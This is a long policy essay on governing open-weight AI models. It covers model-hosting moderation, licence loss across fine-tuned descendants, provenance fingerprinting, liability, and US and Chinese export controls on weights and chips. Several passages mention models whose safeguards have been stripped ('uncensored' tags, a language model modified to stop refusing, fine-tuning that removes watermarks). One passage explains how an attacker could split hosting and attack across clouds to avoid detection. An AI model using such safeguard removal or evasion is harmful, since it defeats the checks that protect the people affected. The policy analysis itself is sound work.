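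Hugging Face had no policy for its first well-known moderation case. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open language model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of 4chan, let it post there over 30,000 times and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Gorwa and Veale (2024) report in *Moderating model marketplaces* that the company's chief executive first offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features that let visitors try it with a click, but staff later blocked access altogether. The company has since written a policy under which moderators consider where a model comes from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it.

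A platform can judge a model by what its maker intends, by what people have already done with it, or by what they are likely to do with it. Gorwa and Veale point out that intent is the easiest to judge, because a moderator can read the title and description. Judging actual or likely misuse takes investigators or tests, and a platform with millions of models can't test them all.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face removed a model offered for cyberattacks. In July it hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored", which indicate that somebody has removed the safeguards, and many are still there. Intent seems to explain the difference, since models without safeguards have legitimate uses. The company itself needed a model that would handle attack code when it investigated its own break-in, and evaluators testing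 the worst case need versions that don't refuse requests. But someone who uploads a hacking model may avoid removal simply by describing it more blandly.

Platforms can also remove too much. In 2023 Hugging Face took down a model that apparently let people make China's leader, Xi Jinping, sing whatever they liked. It cited a clause in the underlying software's licence that forbade religious and political activities, so it removed political satire because of one project's private rule. GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, angered security researchers in 2021 by removing code that demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's mail software. Researchers routinely publish such code once a fix exists. GitHub eventually adopted a narrow rule that applies when somebody uses GitHub's servers to deliver malware in an active attack. A similar rule for models would leave nearly every hacking model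 online, because the attacks would run elsewhere.

Platform law put little pressure on model-hosting sites when Gorwa and Veale examined it. The main duties in the EU's Digital Services Act apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in 2023. The AI Act does not treat a platform as a model's developer or user, although regulators can order removals under broader product safety rules.

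Gated downloads can also help make a licence enforceable. Hugging Face lets uploaders require people to accept a licence before downloading a model, and courts are more likely to hold people to terms they clicked to accept than to terms that were merely available to read.

### What happens after a removal

Removing a model from one site often moves it to another. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight platforms for image models whose descriptions advertised a use that at least one major platform prohibits or restricts, and found 23,947. One of the eight, CivArchive, collects models from other sites and publishes no content policy. Civitai, the largest source, had already removed 997 of the 8,318 models they found on CivArchive. When Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025, a large batch of its models appeared on CivArchive the next day. Civitai gained 446 new models of this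 kind in May, compared with 451 in April.

The study counts a model as harmful if any one of seven platforms restricts its purpose, so its totals need careful interpretation. Three-quarters of the models are for sexual or nude images, many of which are allowed on Civitai and in many countries. Few people would dispute the label for the 1,105 models categorised as depicting minors in sexual contexts, or for models that make deepfakes of real people without their consent.

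CivArchive mostly links to files hosted on other sites, chiefly Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 files to 942 Hugging Face repositories, the folders in which people share models, belonging to only 424 accounts. Four-fifths of the repositories had no description or an empty one, so moderators who rely on descriptions and users' reports would easily miss them. Hugging Face could still block access to many of these copies if it looked for them.

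Wang and colleagues suggest that platforms share hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents, so that each can recognise files another has removed. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so this catches only exact copies, but many archivists leave the files unchanged. For example, two of the repositories contained the same 9,982 files, judging by their names.

A shared list helps only if platforms act on it. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), users archived more than 5,000 models and uploaded them to Hugging Face in breach of its rules on sexual content, and some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that a European watchdog tried nine leading image tools on the platform and seven would undress a woman when given a plain instruction. Slow moderation does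 more damage with a model than with a picture, because everyone who downloads the model before the platform removes it can keep making pictures with it.

### How much hardware a copy needs

Someone who has the files also needs a machine that can hold them. The memory for the weights alone is

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each, which quantisation can reduce to about 4. At 4 bits, a model with 975 billion parameters, slightly more than Thinking Machines' Inkling has, needs about 490 gigabytes (975 × 4 ÷ 8). A common type of data-centre chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes seven chips.

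| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | 80 GB chips needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | None: it fits on a laptop |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 1,506 GB | 377 GB | 5 |
| The example above | 975 billion | 1,950 GB | 488 GB | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | 18 |

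The 975-billion-parameter model also needs memory for the text it is processing, so an operator would probably run it on a standard eight-chip server. Most individuals would have to rent one.

This obstacle gets smaller as compression improves. KIberblick gives a minimum of 217 gigabytes for GLM-5.3, or about 2.3 bits per weight, which would fit on three chips. A user who accepts slow answers can also keep the weights in a computer's ordinary memory. Small models are improving too, so a laptop will eventually run models with abilities that need a rented server today.

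### What inference providers and clouds can learn

An inference provider handles its customers' requests, so it can run most of the same checks as a model's own host. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, lists what a company with an API can see long before any regulator: how customers open accounts, how they pay, whether they use proxies to hide, and what patterns their requests form. Stout therefore thinks companies that provide access to models may be able to prevent misuse at the lowest cost, and would rather police these companies than the weights. The argument is mainly about American laboratories that want to stop distillation of their own models, but it also applies to companies that serve another developer's open model. It doesn't apply to users who don't need a provider.

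Providers don't always use this ability. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the image models they studied on offer through two inference providers, all but two of them at Runware. They couldn't see how often customers used the models. Klyman (2024) notes in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers of generative AI services to act against illegal use, for instance by warning or suspending the user. Such a duty applies to the service provider regardless of who trained the model.

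A cloud company that only rents out chips knows much less. The table is based on a customer who rents a server, installs an open-weight model and runs it without the company's help.

| Question | What the cloud company can tell |
|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | The name and payment details the customer gave |
| How big is the model? | An upper limit, from the memory of the rented chips |
| Which model is it? | Sometimes a good guess, if the server fetches 490 GB from a known platform |
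| Who uses it? | Whether the server exchanges data with a few addresses or thousands |
| What do people ask it? | Nothing, unless the company reads the customer's data |
| Is the server attacking other computers? | Often, from unusual outgoing traffic or a victim's complaint |

A cloud company could technically look inside most of the machines it rents out. Its contracts and privacy law usually forbid this without a good reason, and a hospital would be unlikely to rent from a company that did it routinely. Some chips can also encrypt a customer's data while they work on it, so even the machine's owner can't read it.

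The size of a computing job does not reveal misuse either. Using eight chips for a weekend takes 384 chip-hours, which cost $768 at $2 per chip-hour. A training run at the EU's threshold takes about 15,000 times as many chip-hours, so a customer check designed to find large training runs would miss the weekend job.

The most practical check for a cloud company is to verify its customers' identities, keep those records and respond quickly to complaints. If a rented server starts probing a hospital's network, the company can switch it off and tell the police who paid for it. A careful attacker would run the model on one company's chips and launch the attack from somewhere else, so that the complaint never reaches the company hosting the model.

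### Applications and payments

Many people use an open-weight model without knowing it, inside a chatbot, a photo editor or a company's help page. The company behind the application can see its individual users, while the inference provider often sees only the company. The company can also require an account, keep logs and close the accounts of people who misuse the product. App stores can refuse to list the application, and payment companies can refuse to process its payments.

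Some applications are built for misuse. Wang and colleagues found 1,102 GitHub projects that used the image models they studied, and judged 15 of them to be designed for harmful services. These included sexual chatbots, one of which offered a character described as a 17-year-old girl. That chatbot combined an image model with a language model that someone had modified to stop it refusing requests.

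The makers of such models often want to earn money, and for that they need companies that can refuse to serve them. In the study, 43% of the links to outside services went to sites where people pay for content, such as Patreon and Ko-fi. One operation connected 668 models across three platforms. It took orders for new models through a Google form with a price list and displayed 914 finished commissions in a Google document. Removing one of those models from a platform would barely have affected the business, but Google could have closed the order form. Refusing service works only against people who sell something, and they can move to another payment service.

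### Whom licences and use policies bind

A developer can also forbid certain uses, either in the licence or in a separate acceptable-use policy. Klyman collected such policies from 30 developers in 2024 and counted 127 different restrictions. Twenty-six policies explicitly banned disinformation, but only seven named weapons. Developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies.

Most of the popular open-weight models have no such policy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Of these, 425 had an explicit licence, but only 106 had a use policy. About 61% had a permissive open-source licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. Another 18%, including Meta's Llama models, had a custom licence with use restrictions. Google's Gemma models, a further 3%, had a separate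 use policy.

Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19% of the sample, but neither their model cards nor their licences mention it. A user could argue that the policy doesn't apply, because nobody told them about it and the Apache licence grants broad rights without restricting how the models are used. According to the position paper, it is also doubtful that model weights qualify for copyright, which generally requires a human author. If they don't, a user may not need the developer's permission, and the developer would have to show that the user agreed to a contract. A click on a gated page is good evidence of agreement, but a user can get a copy from CivArchive without that click.

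In practice these terms bind companies that have something to lose, such as a bank, whose lawyers will read Meta's licence before it builds on Llama. Moonshot has even more leverage, because a large cloud company needs a separate agreement to sell access to Kimi K3, and Moonshot could use that agreement to require identity checks or bans. Klyman notes that contracts between developers and the companies that distribute their models often contain use restrictions. Requiring hosts to sign such agreements may be the most useful thing a licence can do for oversight, since it turns a rule that nobody can enforce against millions of users into a duty for a few hosts. A developer that uses an Apache licence gives up this leverage. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can run OpenAI's gpt-oss on isolated, classified computers without having any relationship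 with OpenAI or negotiating a usage policy.

#### Llama and the Chinese military

Meta's licence for Llama prohibited military use. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes as evidence that such terms are hard to enforce. The allegation dates from 2024, when news reports described a research paper on a military chatbot built on an early Llama model. Some of the researchers worked for an institute of the Chinese army. Meta called any such use unauthorised.

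The public record shows that researchers experimented with the model, but it's unclear whether soldiers ever used the result. The case became known because the researchers published their work. A lawsuit against a foreign army would have been pointless, but the ban did hold back American defence contractors. Within days of the reports, Meta announced an exception for them and for US national security agencies.

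### How restrictions disappear along the chain

Even a user who wants to obey the original terms may be unable to find them. A fine-tuned model's weights carry over the original's abilities but not its licence, which the uploader has to state again. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often the terms are lost this way. They collected the records of 2,142,823 Hugging Face repositories in October 2025, worked out which models derived from which, and traced the descendants of 1,916 models with ethical restrictions.

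The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. After h steps it was roughly

share = (1/2)^(h / 1.31)

which gives 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. Xu and colleagues also asked whether the public record was good enough to decide which restrictions applied at all. At seven steps it was good enough for only 9% of models. They call this depth the "governance horizon". The name makes the problem sound more distant than it is, because the record was already inadequate for 62% of the models just one step from the original.

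In Python's public library of software packages, restrictions also fade at first but then level off. Each package lists its dependencies in machine-readable form, so a user can trace the terms back. Xu and colleagues simulated similar fixes for models. Making each model inherit its parent's terms achieved nothing if the platform enforced the rule in fewer than half of the unclear cases, since many families have no ancestor with clear terms. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence, with a restrictive one as the default, worked much better. At 75% enforcement, it moved the horizon to about 20 steps on average, though the result varied widely between runs. This would make restrictions visible, which is necessary for people to obey them but does not ensure that they will. The legal duty may still apply even when the record of it is lost.

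Licences written for AI models often prohibit uses such as surveillance. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that these licences were kept in only 4.2% of the steps from a model to an application. Of 321 applications with a stated licence that used StarCoder, a model for writing code, 314 did not repeat StarCoder's licence label. This probably overstates the loss. A programmer can legitimately put an MIT licence on their own code while the model it calls keeps its original terms, and anyone who downloads StarCoder from its official page will still see those terms. But a company that checks only the application's label won't learn that a restriction exists.

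People also neglect conditions that are easy to meet. Permissive licences require users to pass on the licence text and the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95.8% of the models with a permissive label lacked the full licence text. Only 5.75% of the applications that used models with complete notices kept those notices. This looks like carelessness rather than defiance, and a developer who relies on a use policy has to expect the same.

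### Tracing a copy back to its source

If labels get lost, investigators can try to recognise the model itself. They may want to warn other users of the same version, or show that a company is selling a model in breach of its licence. There are several methods, and they need different kinds of access:

- A hash identifies an exact copy of a file and fails after any change.
- A comparison of weights can reveal a fine-tuned copy, because light fine-tuning moves most weights only slightly. The investigator needs the suspect's files.
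- A behavioural fingerprint is a set of unusual questions to which one family of models gives characteristic answers. It can work through an API, without the files.
- A watermark is a pattern that the developer plants on purpose, either in the weights or in the way the model chooses words.

A determined person can defeat all of these methods. Heavy further training or merging several models blurs a fingerprint. Distilling the model into a new one produces weights unrelated to the original's, although some characteristic phrasing may survive. Users can disable a watermark that the software adds, and fine-tuning can remove one trained into the weights, as it can any other safeguard.

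Fingerprints are more promising for record-keeping, where few people are trying to hide a model's origins. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) uses them to fill in missing information about models. A platform could use this method to restore missing records of which models derive from which, and to find unlabelled descendants of a model with a serious flaw. It would have to check the matches by hand before removing anything. If a test wrongly matched one unrelated model in a thousand, a search of Hugging Face's 2.1 million repositories would produce about 2,100 false matches.

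Some developers of image models trace copies more crudely, by putting a long string of politically sensitive Chinese phrases in the model's description. Wang and colleagues describe 12 such models. The developers can search for the string to find unauthorised copies, and a strictly moderated Chinese platform may delete such a copy automatically, but neither works if someone has edited the string out of the description.

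All these methods identify the model but not the person using it. If police find that a fraudster's messages came from a version of Qwen, they still have several million possible suspects.

### Laws against the harmful act

Breaking into a hospital's network is a crime whether the attacker uses Claude, a downloaded model or no AI at all. Laws like this don't depend on anyone controlling the weights. They also don't restrict a hospital that uses the same model to write letters. No restriction on the model itself can separate harmful uses from legitimate ones as precisely.

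Some laws already cover what people make with a model. In England and Wales, the offence of sharing intimate images applies even if a picture only appears to show the victim, so an AI-made picture could well qualify. Gorwa and Veale describe British laws that also cover the tool itself. The law on child abuse images includes data that someone can convert into an indecent "pseudo-photograph", and they think some image models would meet this definition. The law on terrorism covers information likely to be useful to someone preparing an attack. It is unsettled when a general model that could produce such material, but has many other uses, counts as the material itself. Proposals to ban hosting certain models would settle this by naming the models.

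Victims can also sue. Gomes wants commercial distributors of open-weight models to bear a proportionate share of responsibility for foreseeable harm, and points to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that sells a medical chatbot built on an open model therefore faces more liability risk under it than the hobbyist who fine-tuned the model.

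The police usually learn of a crime only when somebody reports it. They can then use evidence that does not depend on the model, such as a ransom payment, a seized laptop or a cloud company's records. The threat of prosecution deters people who live within reach of the courts and expect to be caught, but not a hacker whose government protects him. Harm on the scale of an epidemic has to be prevented, because punishing those responsible afterwards is not enough.

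### Which users the checks reach

The checks work best on people with a reputation and a business to protect, and on those who need more hardware than they own. The table applies the checks to five invented users.

| User | Who can still see or refuse them | How they could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital that runs a model on its own servers | Its own lawyers, and the health regulator | It has little reason to |
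| A start-up that sells a chatbot through an inference provider | The provider, app stores, payment companies and the courts | By changing provider |
| A pupil who makes sexual images of a classmate on a laptop | The platform that offers the model, and the police after a report | By using an archived copy |
| A criminal group that runs a very large model on rented chips | The cloud company, if it checks identities | With a false name, or a less curious cloud company |
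| A foreign army with its own data centre | Nobody outside its own government | It doesn't need to |

The pupil is the hardest case for a release committee, because the harm is common and nearly every check comes too late. A platform can make the model harder to find, which probably stops some pupils who would have acted on impulse. If a pupil goes ahead anyway, nobody else notices the misuse until the classmate sees the result.

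Whether anyone can check the criminal group depends largely on the model's size. If the model needs eight chips or more, a developer can ask before publication which companies are likely to host it and whether they know their customers. The developer can also write conditions for commercial hosts into the licence. These steps make misuse harder for other groups, but they won't stop one that owns its chips or rents them under a false name. If the model fits on a laptop, the committee should assume that no one will check the user before the harm occurs.

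## Bans, sanctions and export controls on open weights

A government that finds these checks too weak can restrict the weights or act against the company that publishes them. The table sorts its main options by when they usually take effect.

| Measure | When it acts | Who must comply | How officials would notice a breach | Copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to test | Before publication | The developer | No test report appears, or outsiders find a danger it left out | Keep working |
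| Ban on publishing | At publication | The developer, and anyone who uploads a copy | The files appear online | Keep working, though sharing them may be illegal |
| Export control | When technology leaves the country | Whoever sends it | Licence records, customs checks, tip-offs | Generally outside US rules once public |
| Ban on hosting or business use | After publication | Platforms, inference providers, clouds, businesses | Searches of public catalogues, audits, complaints from staff | Businesses must stop using theirs; private copies keep working |
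| Sanctions on a developer | Usually after a release | Anyone who deals with the company | Contracts, payments, shipments | Keep working |

Bans, sanctions and export controls do not delete weights already on private computers, so they affect future releases far more than past ones. Some breaches are much easier to detect than others. If a company publishes a forbidden model under its own name, officials can find out the same day. After an anonymous leak like LLaMA's, they know about the breach but may not know whom to punish. If a business quietly runs a forbidden model on its own servers, officials may never find out.

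A ban on business use has a rough precedent. In 2024 the US Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans or sending them updates. People who already had the software could keep using it at their own risk. The ban was still effective because antivirus software is of little use without updates, whereas a downloaded model doesn't need updates to work.

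The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations to which nobody may send certain American goods, software or technology without a licence. It restricts what a company receives, so Americans could still download Moonshot's Kimi K3 if the department listed Moonshot. The Treasury can impose broader sanctions that forbid Americans to do business with a company at all. These would affect K3 more than DeepSeek's R1. K3's licence requires large cloud companies to sign an agreement with Moonshot, which American ones could no longer do, whereas a company can host R1 without dealing with DeepSeek.

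### Why US export law misses published weights

Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal rules that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology and information across borders. The Commerce Department's rules exclude "published" information, which, according to Lawfare, must meet specific criteria, including being generally available to the public. A company may therefore need a licence to send secret weights to a laboratory in Beijing, but it generally does not need one to post the same weights publicly, even though that laboratory can then download them.

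A developer that shares a model and its safety tests with a few foreign partners before release could face more questions under export law than one that publishes without doing so. A gated download for 50 approved researchers is harder to describe as generally available than an open one. Confidential test results generally don't qualify, according to Lawfare.

The January 2025 rule on advanced chips, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, also created an export classification for model weights, ECCN 4E091. The classification covered the weights of the most advanced closed models and exempted published weights. In effect, it applied to files that their owners already had strong commercial reasons to keep secret. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally remove most of it, including the classification for weights, until 19 November 2026,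 according to a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The US government could try to write a new rule that treats publishing weights as an export. It did this with strong encryption programs in the 1990s, on the grounds that foreigners could download them. Programmers printed the code in books, which the rules did not cover, and sent the books abroad. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the rules unconstitutionally restricted speech. The court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in early 2000. Judges might see weights differently, since people don't learn ideas by reading 2.8 trillion numbers, but an American ban on publishing them would probably face the same free-speech challenge.

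An export rule would also do nothing about the models that now worry Washington, because export controls do not regulate imports. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* describes an American debate from before DeepSeek-R1, in which one side feared that China would misuse American open models. By July 2026, the most disputed models were Chinese ones that Americans were downloading.

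### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

The directive that led Anthropic to shut down two models in June 2026 raised a different legal problem. The Commerce Department required a licence as if Anthropic were exporting the models, although Claude Fable 5's weights never left the company's control and foreign customers only sent questions and received answers. Khawam draws attention to the legal basis for treating such access as an export.

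There is a good argument that providing access to a hosted model is not an export. The customer receives text and can't copy the model, and in 2009 the Commerce Department advised that renting out computing capacity over the internet is a service to which its export rules do not apply. But a model can give a foreign engineer the kind of technical help that the rules restrict. According to Just Security, frontier models can probably generate controlled technical information, including information about weapons. The export rules were written for single transfers of fixed information between known parties, whereas a hosted model continually produces new answers for people its provider may not know. Requiring a license for each sensitive answer would be unworkable, so officials are tempted to require one for the whole model.

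If developers need a licence to give foreign customers hosted access to a model but not to publish its weights, the law favours the form of release with less oversight, because developers that publish weights give up the ability to log and ban users. Few companies would publish their best model to avoid needing a licence, since they would lose the income from it, but the requirement could influence the decision for a model that earns little. The department lifted the licence requirement on 30 June without settling the question.

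### The charges against Moonshot

A few days before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, several American officials attacked the company on X. According to Uren, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of building "a sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table." Moonshot was also accused of using banned Nvidia chips to develop K3. Nvidia's chief executive disputed this, according to Stan (2026) in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*.

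The officials asserted distillation in their posts but did not show how much of K3's ability came from it. Uren quotes Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, who did not think the model's performance could "be explained away by distillation", although OpenAI competes with Moonshot and would gain from the opposite conclusion. Uren also quotes Nathan Lambert, who studies open models and thinks people overstate distillation's effect. Both could be right even if Moonshot copied a great many answers.

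Both charges concern how Moonshot made K3, and they would be just as serious if the company had never published the weights. A penalty for distillation or smuggled chips might deter those practices, but it would not affect a developer that trained a more dangerous model without either and then published it. Stout thinks the more plausible case against Chinese open weights is about trade. Bessent had warned that "open source is not open season on American IP", and Stout takes such language to mean that the models are being treated like cheap goods that a country dumps abroad to win a market. A government may have reasons to fight dumping, but a release committee shouldn't treat them as evidence that the weights are unsafe.

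Threats of this kind also depend on wider relations with China. A Shenzhen trade bulletin reported on 22 June that the Commerce Department had put off adding more than a hundred Chinese companies to the Entity List. Bessent threatened to use the list a month later.

### The industry letter and Anthropic's answer

On 24 July more than 200 companies and organisations signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter on Microsoft's website opposing early restrictions. The signatories include Google, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Hugging Face and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. They say open weights let a start-up or a university build on an advanced model without training one, and protect customers from depending on a single supplier. They also want distillation to remain legal as an ordinary technique, with targeted remedies against unlawful copying of closed models.

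The letter's signatories acknowledge the main risk, which is that developers can't control weights once they are published and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They argue that attackers will have advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can fail too, in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Many signatories sell chips, rent out computers or build products on other people's models, so free models raise demand for what they sell. Stout calls this strategy "commoditizing a complement". The companies therefore have a commercial motive to defend open weights, but their arguments still have to be judged on the evidence.

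Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July, after some people accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its business. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated one and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest worry is that an authoritarian government might build more powerful models than the United States has. He argues that open weights are irrelevant to that, since the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to an army. His secondary worry is that models could be misused in cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that their own behaviour could go wrong. He thinks open weights may add to these risks, but that a ban on use by American businesses would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses."

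Amodei instead proposes that the United States keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He admits that the tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because China would benefit from it too.

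Amodei and the letter's signatories disagree most sharply about defence. Amodei doubts that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and he worries about biology in particular. A capable model might help somebody quickly turn widely available materials into a dangerous virus, while vaccines and other defences take years to deploy. The letter's examples come from computer security, where defenders can use the same model as attackers to search for the same flaws and patch them. Both sides may be right about their own area, so a law that treats hacking and biology alike will probably be wrong for one of them.

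### China's draft export list

Chinese officials also discussed limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models in early July, meeting with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The talks covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology as well. Ten days later, President Xi Jinping promised at a conference in Shanghai to promote Chinese open-source models abroad, Tan (2026) reports in *China wants the world to use its AI*. Publishing weights had helped Beijing by winning foreign users and supporting its claim that AI should benefit everyone. Uren expected the policy to become uncomfortable once the models could carry out serious attacks.

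On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). The controls would not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers.

New open-source releases, however, would qualify for automatic licences and could leave the country almost as soon as the exporter files the form, a ministry spokesman said, according to Xinhua, the state news agency. So China would treat the first publication of a restricted technology as an export but, for now, let it through. American law has no such step. A government that already licenses releases can later slow or stop them by changing its conditions, without creating a new system. *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in The Straits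 Times, likewise reads the draft as a sign that Beijing could shut off the supply, even though it is not doing so.

The ministry also clearly answered the question that Washington had left open in June. A company exports a restricted Chinese model's technology if it installs the model on computers abroad, but not if foreigners use the model through an API, a website or an app. The distinction depends on who controls the technology, since a model on Chinese servers stays under its provider's supervision. The ministry makes an odd exception for lightweight versions that run on a user's own device, which it also does not count as exports.

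Some of the listed technologies are directly relevant to open weights. Across all three fields, the draft would prohibit 14 technologies and restrict 26. The prohibited group includes AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, and the restricted group includes AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, according to the ministry's answers on 凤凰网. A general model such as GLM-5.3 can find flaws and write attacks, though nobody built it only for those tasks. If officials classed such a model as a prohibited technology, its developer could not publish it, because automatic licences are for restricted technologies. Most entries have technical criteria, so much will depend on how officials apply them to models with many uses.

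A temporary duty to register took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the final list takes effect. Before exporting a listed technology, a company must tell the ministry what it is, who will receive it, in which country and for what purpose. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. This requirement suits a sale to a named buyer better than an upload that anyone may download. Even so, *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account linked to the state broadcaster as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same account said AI companies could carry on business as usual.

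Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. The draft could affect the supply of open-weight models more than anything the US government does, because Chinese companies make most of the heavily used ones and cannot easily ignore their own government. But the ministry's stated purposes are China's security, control of its technology and international cooperation, so the ministry may not restrict a model that would mainly harm foreign hospitals.

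### Washington turns to chips

The Commerce Department's next major rule targeted computing power. On 15 November, its export agency announced controls on remote access to advanced chips, to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they are not allowed to buy. Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS (2026). It took effect four days after the announcement, when the agency also removed the old classification for weights.

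The rule requires a licence for the chips, wherever they are going, if the seller knows that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. It does not classify remote use of a computer as an export. Morrison Foerster gives the computing limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, a common high-end chip of the previous generation, has about 15,800 units, so the limit is equal to roughly 760 H100s. A training run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about ten months on that many chips. The limit applies to the combined total for networked data centres, but a customer might still divide its work among unconnected ones.

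Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass the chips on.

This comes close to the first of Amodei's three measures. If it works, the next Chinese frontier model will take longer to train, whether or not its developer publishes the weights. The rule does not affect K3 or GLM-5.3, and it barely affects the people who fine-tune them. It also does not distinguish between developers that test their models carefully and those that don't.

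### How far the law should go

Opponents of early restrictions have a better argument than their appeals to innovation. An American ban on publishing weights would bind only the developers that American regulators can already question. Just Security argues that universities and smaller governments would then build on Chinese models. There could be as many open models as before, but fewer from companies subject to American courts. The opponents' case is weaker where the letter calls restrictions "premature", because it gives no level of danger at which a restriction would be timely. Its signatories could make the same objection to any rule.

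Testing open and closed models equally avoids deciding in advance that open weights are good or bad. Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but sees no reason to excuse their developers from duties to reduce risk, because ordinary use of open models causes foreseeable harm, just as it does with closed ones. Two models with identical abilities can still get different verdicts, because a host's filters and user bans count in its favour. Some developers will call that discrimination, but it is fair as long as the test measures the harm people could do with each release. A test alone doesn't prevent harm, though, and Amodei's statement doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails.

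A legal safe harbour would protect developers of open weights from liability for what strangers do with their copies. It deserves support if developers must earn it by running a worst-case test, letting outsiders check it and publishing the results before the weights. A small company would know what it has to do and could afford to publish, while a careless one could still be sued. The exclusion for published information in US export law already works like an unconditional safe harbour, since a developer gets it by publishing and need not test anything. Under a conditional safe harbour, developers may meet the requirements and then stop looking for other risks. A legislature could limit this by protecting them from liability only for the kinds of harm they tested for, and by denying protection to anyone who hid a bad result.

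Prohibition above a danger level would leave most open models untouched. Its supporters rely on the fact that publication is irreversible. Suppose that waiting a year costs society B in lost benefits, that publishing now causes a disaster with probability p which a year of preparation would have prevented, and that the disaster would cost H. Waiting is the better choice if

p × H > B

If B is $5 billion and H is $10 trillion (both invented figures), waiting is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.05%, or one in 2,000. For a model that could help start a pandemic, even a small probability would justify a ban. No current test can distinguish a probability of one in 2,000 from one in 20,000, so the officials who set the level would rely largely on judgement. They would also have to subtract any disaster risk that would remain if a foreign developer published an equivalent model during the year.

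These positions are easier to combine than the dispute of July 2026 suggests. A law could require tests of all highly capable models, protect developers whose models pass, and forbid publication only if the tests show a serious danger that the developer cannot reduce. That would be reasonable for biology now, because the harm could be enormous and defence is slow. In hacking, a ban would more often take a useful tool from defenders, and it may be enough to delay publication for several months while they fix vulnerabilities.

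### Who would obey a ban

The usual objection to any ban is that only law-abiding people would obey it, and this is largely true of a ban on business use. Such a ban would stop an American bank, which was never likely to attack anyone, from running K3 on its own servers. It would also have stopped Hugging Face from using a Chinese model to investigate its break-in. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) adds that everyone outside the United States could still use the models, so American researchers would be at a disadvantage and the threat of attack would remain. A legislature could exempt security work, but defenders need such a model installed before an attack, so the exemption would cover a large part of the economy.

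Supporters of a ban on hosting reply that platforms and clouds obey the law, and that many people who break it depend on them. If the United States forbade the hosting of K3, Hugging Face would have to remove the files and American inference providers would have to stop serving the model. Compliance would be easy to check, because both advertise what they offer. Anyone who wanted to misuse K3 would then have to get the files elsewhere and rent three standard eight-chip servers, which cost about $2,300 for a weekend at $2 per chip-hour.

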